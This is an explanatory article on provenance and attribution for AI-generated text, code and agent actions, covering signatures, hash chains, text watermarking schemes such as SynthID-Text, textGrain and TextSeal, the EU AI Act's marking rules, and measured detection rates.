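# Provenance and attribution for AI-generated text, code and agent actions

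## What provenance records claim and what they are made of

Provenance is the history of where a thing came from and who has handled it. A provenance record for an AI system's output gives the origin of a text, a piece of code or an action, and is either attached to the output or stored where someone can look it up. Attribution is a person's conclusion, drawn from such evidence, that a particular person, model, agent or earlier work is the source. The two often don't match, because a record can be false and an attribution can be correct without any record.

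Suppose a small retailer asks an agent, meaning a language model with tools that let it act, to find out why customers are returning more goods. The agent reads the sales database, writes an eight-page report with a forty-line Python script in the appendix, and emails the PDF to the retailer's outside accountant with a two-sentence covering note. The accountant has never heard of the agent. On opening the attachment she could reasonably ask:

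- Was AI involved, and in which parts?
- Which model produced the words and the script?
- Which agent was it, that is, which installation, with which instructions and tools?
- On whose behalf did it act, and did that person or organisation (the principal) allow it to send the email?
- Did any of the text or code come from somebody else's work?
- Has anything changed since the agent finished?

Answering one of these questions rarely answers the next. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, warn against conflating several of them. In their scheme, a model is a set of trained weights, so two companies that run the same weights are running the same model, even if it behaves very differently for each. An agent is a configuration built on top of the model: a system prompt (its standing instructions), a persona, access to tools, and credentials. Any of these can change while the model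 stays the same. Below the agent is the workload, a single process running on one machine at one moment. Delegated identity is the permission granted by a principal, which a model, an agent or a workload can carry.

It can be hard to tell afterwards which agent acted. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another. If three of the retailer's agents share a key, the mail server's log will show the same key for all three.

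### Claims, marks, matches and guesses

The accountant's simplest evidence is a claim by the producer. The retailer's software can write the name of the agent, the model and the time into the PDF. Anyone can type such a line, so on its own she can rely on it only as far as she trusts whoever sent the file. A digital signature makes it more reliable if the producer created a key beforehand and she has a sound way of learning whose key it is, but she still depends on the producer's honesty. A claim can in principle address all six questions, and for some of them she has little other evidence. For example, the retailer's permission to send an email leaves no trace in the wording of the report.

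A watermark is a mark inside the content itself, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that is created and detected with a secret key. The model's provider must turn on watermarking before the agent starts writing. Unlike a note in the file's metadata, the watermark stays with the words when someone copies them out of the PDF. The accountant has to trust whoever holds the key and runs the test. A positive result indicates only that software using that key probably generated much of the passage. It gives no information about the retailer or its instructions.

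To learn whether the script came from someone else, she needs to check it against earlier works that someone has already collected and indexed. She can do this without the cooperation of the retailer or the model's provider. She relies on the index for its coverage and dates, but once it turns up a candidate, she can compare the two scripts herself. It is harder to tell why they overlap, since both may draw on the same textbook, and forty lines of routine file handling can match by chance.

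Guessing from style needs the least preparation. A classifier trained on samples of human and machine writing will give a verdict on any text, but the less the text resembles those samples, the less reliable the verdict, and the accountant has no way to check the resemblance. In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code for companies under EU law, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) call recognizing AI output without any surviving mark "forensic detection". They judged it not yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements, and they let companies that offer it restrict the results to verified experts.

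A missing signature or watermark proves very little. A person may have written the report, the agent may have run on a model whose provider adds no marks, or somebody may have pasted the text into a new file.

### Hashes, chains and signatures

Signed claims rest on a few pieces of mathematics, the first of which is the hash function. It turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a very common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop to the sentence changes those digits to ef537f25. Anyone can compute a SHA-256 hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

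So if the accountant gets the report's hash through a channel she trusts, she can compare it with the hash of her own copy. If they match, her copy is identical to the report that was hashed, but she can't tell from a mismatch whether the change matters, because a harmless re-save of the PDF changes the hash just as a forged sales figure does.

A hash chain extends this to a list of events. Here is a toy version, small enough to do by hand. Give each event in the agent's log a number: 5 for "wrote report", 12 for "wrote script", 20 for "sent email". To get each new hash, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number of the new event, and keep the remainder after division by 33. Starting from zero:

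- 7 × 0 + 5 = 5, remainder **5**
- 7 × 5 + 12 = 47, remainder **14**
- 7 × 14 + 20 = 118, remainder **19**

Suppose someone replaces the first event with another whose number is 6. The chain becomes 6, 21, 2. Anyone who wrote down only the final 19 can tell that the log has changed. Dropping the second event would also be detectable, because the chain would end in 22. But the log's keeper can alter an entry and recompute everything after it, leaving a consistent chain, so the protection works only if someone else holds the 19. Transparency logs, which are public records that outsiders can check for tampering, exist to arrange that.

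A digital signature ties the 19 to a key holder. In RSA, one of the older methods, the retailer's software picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11. It publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3. It keeps private a second exponent, 7, which it works out from the primes. To sign 19, the software raises it to the seventh power and divides by 33. The remainder, 13, is the signature. The accountant can check it using only the public numbers. Cubing 13 gives 2197, which leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 33. Had the log been changed to end in 2, the check would still have produced 19, which would not have matched the altered log.

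Both parts of the toy example are easy to break. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key, 7, and an event numbered 38 would be accepted in place of the one numbered 5, because both leave the same remainder. Real RSA keys use products of more than 600 digits, and real hash functions have so many possible values that nobody can find a substitute input by searching.

The accountant now knows that whoever holds the private exponent signed the log, but not who that is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a certain public key belongs to a certain name until a certain date. Her software comes with a list of authorities' public keys. It uses one of those to check the certificate, then uses the key in the certificate to check the log. She now relies on the authority to have verified the name properly and to withdraw the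 certificate if a thief copies the private key, since the thief's signatures would be indistinguishable from the retailer's. Bontcheva and colleagues require companies to keep their signing keys confidential, but make an exception where a system runs on the user's own machine and cannot store a key securely.

A valid signature on any of these records proves which key signed it and that the data has not changed since, but not that the statement is true. The retailer could sign the sentence "a human analyst wrote this report" and every check would succeed. The same limit applies to model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and intended use. Otsuka and colleagues call a model card a disclosure rather than a verifiable credential, because nothing in it guarantees that the company is running the model it describes. Signing the card would establish who published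 the description, but would not provide that guarantee.

### How a model picks its words

Watermarks depend on a different piece of machinery, the way a language model produces text. It works one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At every step the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

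Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose the report has reached "Returns rose because of" and only three continuations are likely: "late" with a score of 2, "poor" with 1 and "faulty" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.665 selects "late", one from 0.665 to 0.910 selects "poor", and a higher one selects "faulty", so a draw of 0.71 gives "poor". The software adds the selected token to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

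This process is called sampling, and it can produce a different report each time from the same request. The accountant therefore cannot determine which model wrote the report just by giving a candidate model the same request and comparing the wording.

Entropy measures how much real choice the model has at a step. It is calculated as H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. The three continuations above give 1.20 bits. A temperature of 0.5 shifts their probabilities towards the most likely one (0.867, 0.117, 0.016) and reduces the entropy to 0.64 bits. At many points in the Python script, the language's grammar will almost determine the next token. If a closing bracket has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01, the entropy is 0.08 bits.

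Text watermarks typically use the secret key to influence which token is drawn, so they need steps where several tokens are plausible. The report's prose has many such steps, and the script has fewer. At a step with almost no entropy, the only way to leave a trace is to write a wrong token. A two-sentence covering note also has few usable steps, because it is so short. Low entropy also makes matching less informative, because where only one token will do, two programmers and a model will all write it, and their agreement is not a sign of copying.

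### The legal setting

European law now requires companies to supply part of this evidence. Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December, and that grace period has ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

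The Act does not prescribe a technique. The Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives more detail for companies that choose to sign it. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July and the European AI Board agreed the next day, so signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by 18 November, 103 of them to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

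Under the Code, AI output should carry both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark wherever the format allows. IPTC (2026), the standards body for news media, interprets the metadata requirement as C2PA, a standard for signed file records, though the Code never names it. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so Bontcheva and colleagues accept a watermark alone. They exempt very short text but expect a watermark in anything longer than 200 tokens, though they concede that it may be less reliable in such text than in very long text. Companies may also log their output, but logs alone do not satisfy the Code. The Code encourages companies to identify the system, its provider and the time of generation, but only permits them to identify the model and its version.

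What counts as output in need of a mark is the subject of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. They do not bind the courts. They reason from the purpose of the rule, which is to help people distinguish AI-generated content and so to limit deception, and they leave out material that has no bearing on that purpose and that people are not meant to perceive, interpret or act upon. On this ground the Commission excludes:

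- source code, on the definition that it is "intended to be interpreted, compiled or executed by a computing system", along with comments that form an integral part of it;
- short sequences such as single words, image captions and interface labels;
- messages that pass only between machines, including those between agents;
- an agent's intermediate reasoning, and actions such as a web request that nobody is meant to perceive directly.

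The Act itself exempts systems from the marking duty to the extent that they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. The European Commission includes spelling and grammar correction, light polishing and machine translation in this exemption. Summaries need a mark, as does rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning.

The Commission's reasoning about source code is questionable, since programmers read code all the time and the accountant may well want to read the script. Code's low entropy would have been a more natural argument for the exclusion, but the Commission does not make it.

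The rules treat each part of the retailer's email differently. The body of the report needs marking, and in a PDF that means both layers if the provider follows the Code. A narrow exemption covers strictly technical output that stays inside a company, but the report went to an outsider. The script needs no mark. The covering note is text for a human reader, but its two sentences fall well under the Code's 200-token threshold. Even a fully compliant report would leave most of the accountant's questions unanswered, partly by design. The European Commission describes the duty as focused on how content came about and "not on who created the content". It wants information about the creator kept out of the marking process, and it does not require providers to keep a full history of origin and changes.

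California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's effective date to 2 August 2026. China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Content, in force since September 2025, do cover text, and Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that complies with Article 50 of the EU AI Act may still violate the Chinese measures.

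## Marking text while a model generates it

The body of the retailer's report needs a watermark, which the provider has to add during sampling. In all the main methods, software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to compute numbers that help choose the next token. Someone with the key can later recompute those numbers from the text and test whether the wording fits them better than expected by chance.

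The numbers come from a pseudorandom function, which always gives the same output for the same input, but whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta whose function uses simple arithmetic. It multiplies the candidate token's ID, the key and each recent token's ID by different large primes, adds the products and scrambles the bits of the sum. Because each position has its own prime, the same tokens in another order give a different number. TextSeal uses the last three tokens, known as the window. *Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026) reports a default window of four tokens in vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models.

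### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed favouring some tokens over others. Before each token, the software uses the key and the window to randomly select part of the vocabulary, such as half, as the green list. It adds a constant to the score of every green token and then turns the scores into probabilities as usual.

In the example "Returns rose because of", if only "poor" is green and the constant is 2, the probability of "poor" rises from 24.5% to 70.5%, and that of "late" falls from 66.5% to 26%. At the next token, a different half of the vocabulary is green. Over several hundred tokens, the report ends up with more green tokens than the half expected by chance.

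The changes don't cancel out. At the script's closing bracket, the only alternative is a wrong token with a probability of 1%. If the wrong token is green and the bracket isn't, the same constant raises the chance of an error to 6.9%. In the opposite case it falls to 0.1%, and if both or neither are green it stays at 1%. The average over these four cases is 2.3%, so the watermark more than doubles the error rate at this step. Some later versions reduce the effect by skipping steps with low entropy or using a smaller constant there, but Sander and colleagues still class them as distortionary, meaning that they change the model's probabilities even on average.

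### Gumbel-max sampling

In 2022, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at OpenAI, proposed to leave the model's probabilities unchanged and replace only the source of randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The players would notice no difference, but someone with a list of their moves could check it against pi.

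Aaronson's method gives each candidate token a keyed number r between 0 and 1. The software raises r to the power 1/p, where p is the token's probability, and picks the token with the largest result. Rialland and colleagues illustrate the sampling with three candidates, "table" at 18%, "mat" at 57% and "chair" at 25%. With keyed numbers chosen here for the sake of example, one draw goes like this:

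| Token | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| mat | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| chair | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

"Mat" is chosen, even though "table" has the larger r. The exponent for "table" is 1/0.18, or about 5.6, which shrinks its number so much that it would have needed an r above 0.89 to be chosen.

Over many windows, "mat" wins exactly 57% of the time. To see why, call its result x. The result for "table" is below x with probability x^0.18, and the result for "chair" with probability x^0.25, so both are below x with probability x^0.43. The probability density of "mat" having the result x is 0.57 · x^(−0.43). Multiplying this density by x^0.43 cancels the powers of x and leaves 0.57, which integrates to 0.57 over x from 0 to 1. The cancellation works for every token because the probabilities sum to 1. When Rialland and colleagues repeated the draw 20,000 times,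 the tokens' shares of wins were close to the original 18%, 57% and 25%.

The method leaves a trace because winning tokens tend to have high keyed numbers. A result in the TextSeal paper implies that when a token with probability p wins, its r averages 1/(1 + p). At the step above, the chosen token's r therefore averages 0.72 over all three outcomes, compared with 0.50 in text unrelated to the key. At the closing bracket, it averages 0.507, which is almost no signal, but the method doesn't make an error there any more likely.

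### Tournaments and entropy budgets

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The software draws candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. In every round, the key and the window give each token a 0 or a 1. The candidate with the higher value advances, and ties are broken at random.

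Suppose the four candidates are "mat", "chair", "mat" and "table", and in the first round "chair" has a 1 and the others have 0. "Chair" beats the first "mat", and the second "mat" beats "table" on a coin toss. In the final, the key gives "mat" a 1 and "chair" a 0, so the model writes "mat". Averaged over all keys, no candidate has an advantage, and all of them came from the model's own distribution, so the method preserves the probabilities on average, as Gumbel-max does. When all four candidates are the same closing bracket, the tournament has no effect. More rounds make the signal stronger and the choice less random. A real system can skip the tournament and calculate how each round would change the probabilities.

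OpenAI's textGrain, from October 2026, makes explicit the tradeoff between a detectable signal and randomness in word choice. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, gave an example to the Chinese journalist 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. A model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". With half of the keys, the probability of "warm" becomes 70%, and with the other half it becomes 30%. The two words remain equally likely across all keys, but any one key favors one of them, which a test can detect. This reduces the entropy of the choice from 1 bit to 0.88, a loss of 12%, whereas Gumbel-max would remove all of it.

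The real procedure has more parts, which Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out:

- The key and the earlier text divide the vocabulary into B blocks and fill a table of B rows and m columns with random numbers.
- The software looks for a way to pair blocks with columns that favours high numbers in the table. The pairing must preserve the total probability of each block and may remove at most a fraction β of the step's entropy. This β is the entropy budget.
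- One column applies at each step. The software draws a block using that column's probabilities, then draws a token within the block in proportion to the model's own probabilities.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that when the number of columns is fixed, this construction's mark is harder to detect than a Gumbel-max mark in heavily edited, low-entropy text. They also built a toy scheme that removed as much entropy as textGrain but remained detectable where textGrain did not. They conclude that the small table causes the weakness, and that an entropy budget doesn't make it inevitable.

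### Getting varied answers from a fixed key

With plain Gumbel-max, if the retailer asks the same question twice, it gets the same report both times, however high the temperature. The same window produces the same keyed numbers and therefore the same first token, which makes the next window the same too, and this continues to the end of the report. The method preserves the probabilities only as an average over many keys, and the provider is using one.

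The same thing can happen within a single answer. When a window recurs, so do its keyed numbers, and the model may pick the same continuation again and fall into a loop. A common remedy is to keep a list of earlier windows and sample normally when one recurs. In May, Sander and colleagues considered repeats rare with windows of three tokens or more, and left this remedy out of most of their tests. But by October, several of the same researchers were writing in *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) that windows repeat often in code and long reasoning.

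TextSeal restores variety with a second key. At each step, the software uses the second key with probability α (0.1 by default) and the first key otherwise, so a 400-token answer will use the second key about 40 times. Whenever the keys lead to different tokens, two answers to the same question can diverge, and after that their windows differ too. Using two keys weakens the signal, because whoever runs the test can't tell which key produced a given token and has to average the scores for both.

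TextSeal2 avoids that loss by merging the keys and adding fresh noise, a technique from the AutoMark scheme. It converts each keyed number to a position on the bell curve, g, and draws a random position η from the same curve. It then computes ρg + √(1 − ρ²)η and converts the result back to a number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.95, a keyed number of 0.70 and a noise value of −1 give 0.57. The squares of the two weights add to 1, so the results are still spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the Gumbel-max proof still holds. The result depends only on the key at ρ = 1 and only on the noise at ρ = 0, which leaves no watermark.

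Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2 December 2026) describes a different method. The provider keeps L keyrings with m keys each, and the software picks one keyring at random for each request without revealing which. A repeated question will probably use a different keyring and so get a different answer. In its published comparison, Mistral used eight keys per ring and between one and 64 rings. Operators can also add the AutoMark noise, which increases variety but slightly weakens the mark. Mistral had the method's guarantees checked by computer in the proof language Lean.

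### Speculative decoding and serving cost

Providers often speed up their models with speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model evaluates them in a single pass. If the small model gave a token the probability q and the large model gives it p, the software accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger.

Suppose the small model gives "table", "mat" and "chair" probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, while the large model gives them 18%, 57% and 25%. The software always accepts "mat" and "chair", but accepts "table" only 60% of the time. When it rejects "table", it picks "mat" or "chair" instead, with odds of 7 to 5, because the small model underestimated them by 7 and 5 percentage points. "Table" is therefore chosen 60% of 30%, or 18%, of the time, and the other two words also match the large model's probabilities.

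The replacement for a rejected draft is hard to watermark. The software has already used the keyed numbers to choose the draft, so reusing them would distort the result. Drawing new random numbers leaves the replacement unmarked, and replacements made up about a third of the text in the TextSeal2 experiments. TextSeal uses its first key for drafts and its second for replacements. With both keys in use, the small model's acceptance rate stayed the same as without a watermark, between 29% and 46% depending on the model.

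TextSeal2 uses the fact that Gumbel-max is mathematically equivalent to a race. Each token runs a distance of −ln r at a speed equal to its probability, and the first to finish is chosen. When the draft token finishes, the distances the other tokens have left are statistically as good as new random numbers. The key determines these distances, so a second race over them can pick a replacement that carries the watermark. This did not reduce the number of accepted tokens. OpenAI's method for textGrain, which compares the two models' watermarked probabilities, reduced the tokens gained per round by 5% in Meta's tests.

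The calculations take little time, partly because most of the vocabulary has dropped out before the draw. Sander and colleagues timed TextSeal and SynthID-Text on an Nvidia H200 chip with models of up to 27 billion parameters. TextSeal added about 0.07 milliseconds per token, or at most 0.3%. SynthID-Text added about 0.24 milliseconds, or 0.4% to 1.1%. The textGrain pairing took 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in Meta's implementation and 0.2 to 0.4 in a stripped-down version. These measurements come from a competitor, and OpenAI's own code may well be faster.

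### Undetectable watermarks

Readers won't notice a 70/30 tilt in one word, but someone who could query the model thousands of times might. With plain Gumbel-max, two queries would be enough to raise suspicion. In 2023 the cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir gave a definition that rules out all such tests. Let D be any efficient program that can send a model as many prompts as it has time for, adapting each to the earlier answers, before guessing whether the model has a watermark. The watermark is undetectable if, for every such D,

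|Pr[D guesses "marked" for the marked model] − Pr[D guesses "marked" for the original]| ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the length of the key, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. So nobody without the key could do noticeably better than guessing. The watermark also can't reduce quality in any way that an efficient test could measure, because such a test would serve as a D.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir also showed how to build an undetectable watermark. In simplified form, the model starts writing with ordinary randomness while the software adds up −log₂ p for each token chosen, where p is the token's probability. Once the total reaches, say, 128 bits, the opening is so improbable that it will almost certainly never occur again. The software then feeds the opening and the key into the pseudorandom function and uses the output as the randomness for the rest of the text. Different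 answers almost certainly get different keyed numbers, so repeating a prompt reveals no pattern. But at 1.2 bits per token, the entropy of the "late", "poor" and "faulty" example, the opening takes about 107 tokens. Changing a single word in the opening also prevents the detector from recomputing the randomness used for the rest.

Pseudorandom codes, which Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024, address this fragility. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a string of bits so that a receiver can correct some errors. In a pseudorandom code, only someone with the key can detect the redundancy. One construction uses a secret list of small groups of positions, chosen so that the bits in each group add up to an even number. Suppose each group has three positions and an editor flips 10% of the bits at random. A group stays even if none or exactly two of its bits flip, which happens 75.6% of the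 time. In an unrelated string, only about half the groups would be even, so with a thousand groups the two cases are easy to tell apart.

The software turns this into a watermark by breaking each choice of token into yes-or-no choices and using the bits of the code as the randomness for them. The text follows the code exactly when both options are equally likely, but often departs from it when one is nearly certain, and the decoder treats these departures like any other error. Inserted and deleted words shift all the later positions, so correcting for them takes an extra layer of coding. Secrecy depends on the assumption that the hidden groups are hard to find. SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal offer the weaker guarantee that the probabilities are right on average over keys.

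### Effects on quality

In the largest test, Dathathri and colleagues served a watermarked model to part of Google Gemini's traffic and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses, with and without the watermark. They found no statistically significant difference, either in these ratings or when raters compared answers side by side. A general decline in quality would have shown up at that scale, but thumbs ratings are a crude measure, and the average could hide a problem limited to a rare type of task.

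Sander and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 6,000 pairs of answers in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese without knowing which answer had the watermark. They preferred the watermarked answer in 643 pairs and the unwatermarked one in 620, and the other 79% were ties. A separate equivalence test put the overall difference well within five percentage points, though the Arabic results were slightly too uncertain to pass on their own.

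Sander and colleagues also ran 12 benchmarks on Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The average score was 70.6% both with and without the watermark at a temperature of 0.6, and 69.1% against 69.3% at a temperature of 1. They describe a drop of one to two points on code, but their scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, fell from 97.0% to 93.3% at the lower temperature and from 98.2% to 94.5% at the higher one. In every case that failed only with the watermark, the model had left out the line that imports a type name. They attribute the gap to noise, because other seeds and keys moved scores on a subset of the benchmarks by similar amounts. That may be right, but a fixed key could also cause the same error repeatedly, because similar problems take the model through the same windows. Running HumanEval with many keys would show whether the key or noise caused the drop.

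Rialland and colleagues tested a two-key watermark on the same model, and there the small coding difference went the other way:

| Benchmark | With watermark | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 79.2% | 77.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.7% | 91.9% |

The error bars overlap on all three. Mistral also found no significant difference for Keyrings in the quality of served answers or on agent benchmarks, and 樊 reports that OpenAI found no meaningful loss on its Astra model. In every test except vLLM's, a company was evaluating its own scheme, but the results agree with one another and with the mathematics.

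None of these tests would detect a loss of variety, because they score answers one at a time. Sander and colleagues expect that loss to harm people who generate many answers to the same prompt, for example to brainstorm or to pick the best of twenty.

### Which providers mark text

Text watermarks were slow to reach products. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had had a watermark ready for about a year and had argued over it internally for two years. The EU's marking duty changed providers' incentives, and by December 2026 the largest providers had either turned watermarks on or announced that they would.

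Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, according to the TextSeal2 paper. Google has also released the code, which other developers can add to their own models as a logits processor. This module adjusts the model's token scores before sampling.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the mark to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and covers the apps, the API, the coding agent Claude Code and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds. For six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or the top_p and top_k settings, which exclude unlikely tokens from the draw. No sampling watermark can work at a temperature of zero, because the software always picks the most likely token and there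 is no draw to influence. If the retailer's agent ran on Opus 4.6 with a low temperature to keep its figures consistent, the report might well carry no detectable mark.

OpenAI has taken a narrower approach. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, dated 5 October, calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The company planned to introduce its textGrain watermark over the following weeks for eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU, on all plans. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI did not publish the eligibility criteria. The watermark is off by default for API customers, but those anywhere can turn it on for certain models. OpenAI was also working with cloud partners and planned to release the technology as open source.

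Mistral started marking text on 2 December, according to its *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*. The mark is always on in its assistant, Vibe, including when Vibe runs other companies' models. Speech transcription and the models that read text from images are exceptions. In the API and in Studio, Mistral's platform for developers, marking is off by default, and API customers have to request it with each call. Mistral says this is because some of them may want to apply their own marking later.

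The law doesn't require source code to be marked, but Anthropic leaves the watermark on when Claude writes code. The watermark can affect comments and arbitrary choices of wording, so the retailer's script could carry a faint mark.

Open-weight models are the biggest gap. The sampling software applies the watermark, so anyone who runs a downloaded model can choose whether to use one. Mistral's self-hosted customers can turn marking on, but they must create and protect the secret values themselves. Training can carry a trace of a watermark into the weights. Sander and colleagues trained a small model on about 2,000 watermarked solutions to mathematics problems and found that its predictions shifted towards the tokens favoured by the teacher model's watermark key. This happened with TextSeal, SynthID-Text and plain Gumbel-max. They scored between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens to measure the shift,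 which is enough to investigate a suspected copy of a model but hundreds of times more than an eight-page report contains.

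## Testing a passage for a watermark

Suppose the provider of the retailer's model did mark the report, and agrees to test a 200-token passage for the accountant. The provider doesn't need to run the model again or look up the retailer's request. With the passage, the key and the function that produced the keyed numbers, its software can do the following:

1. Split the passage into tokens, using the model's own vocabulary.
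2. For each token, recompute its keyed number from the key and the preceding window.
3. Convert each number into a score and add up the scores.
4. Work out how often unmarked text would reach a total at least that high. This frequency is the p-value.
5. Report a watermark if the p-value is below a threshold set in advance, such as 0.1%.

The threshold is also the false positive rate, so at a threshold of 0.1%, about one unmarked passage in a thousand will test positive by chance. The software counts each combination of window and token only once, because a stock phrase that appears twenty times would otherwise count as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

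### The arithmetic of a test

With a green list, the score is a count. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green at each step, and g of the passage's T tokens are green, then

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is how many more green tokens the passage has than expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. When γ is one half, 200 tokens of unmarked text contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7. A passage with 130 green tokens has a z of 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high.

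For Gumbel-max, each token scores −ln(1 − r), where r is its keyed number. An r of 0.5 scores 0.69, while an r of 0.99 scores 4.61, so the total depends heavily on numbers close to 1. In text unrelated to the key, r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the score averages 1 per token. The total over T tokens then follows a gamma distribution with mean T and standard deviation √T, which gives an exact p-value. For 200 unmarked tokens, the total is about 200, give or take 14, and only one passage in a thousand scores above 247.

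How far a marked passage rises above 200 depends on how probable its tokens were. If a winning token had a probability of 0.5, its r behaves like the larger of two random numbers, and its score averages 1 + 1/2. With a probability of 0.25, r behaves like the largest of four, and the average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4. A formula that extends this series to fractions covers the other cases:

| Probability of each chosen token | Average score | Expected total for 200 tokens | Standard deviations above 200 |
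|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.08 | 417 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 300 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 214 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 201 | 0.1 |

Practically every marked passage scores above 247 at a probability of 0.5, but only one or two in a hundred do at 0.9. A longer passage helps because the surplus grows in proportion to T, while the noise grows only in proportion to √T. To reach the 0.1% threshold on average, a text needs about 50 tokens at a probability of 0.5 and about 2,000 at 0.9.

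The retailer's covering note, at perhaps 40 tokens, would be too short for a reliable test even if each word had been an even choice between two options. Passages that restate sales figures, dates and product names are also hard to test, as is the Python script, because the source data determines most of the tokens. When a model proofreads someone's draft, it mostly copies the text, and each copied token is nearly certain, so only the corrections provide much evidence of a watermark. Some proofread or translated text will still test positive, and Anthropic warns that in those cases the ideas and even the wording may have come from someone else.

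### Measured detection rates

Tokens that were nearly certain add noise to the total score without adding signal, so newer tests give them less weight. For TextSeal, Sander and colleagues run a model over the passage to estimate the entropy at each step, then weight the scores from 0.1 to 1, with higher weights for higher entropy. On their test texts, weighting with a compressed model that fits in 1.4 GB of memory lowered the median p-value from about one in 60,000 to one in 1.6 million. Using the 27-billion-parameter model that had written the text lowered it to about one in 160 million, but needed 50 GB of memory.

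Mistral's TextOrca, the detector for its Keyrings watermark, groups tokens by estimated probability and weights the groups. It calculates a conservative p-value, meaning that the real false positive rate should not exceed the stated one. Mistral reports that it detected 91–95% of marked 256-token answers from the company's ML4 model at a false positive target of 0.1%. In that test, the watermarks being compared were set to reduce variety by about the same amount, and Keyrings outperformed SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. It also outperformed them on two Qwen models. TextOrca found more marked answers than TextSeal's own detector when both scored the same TextSeal output.

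Meta's comparison has a different winner. In the TextSeal2 paper, Sander and colleagues tested 200-token answers to everyday questions, written by Qwen3.5-9B, again at 0.1% and with variety held equal:

| Watermark | Detected, ordinary decoding | Detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |
| AutoMark | 91% | 60% |
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% (84% with OpenAI's own method) |
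| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |

Each company came first in its own test, and most of the gaps in the middle column are within the margin of error. The right-hand column is more informative. How a provider speeds up its model can matter more than which watermark it uses, and a customer cannot find out which method was used.

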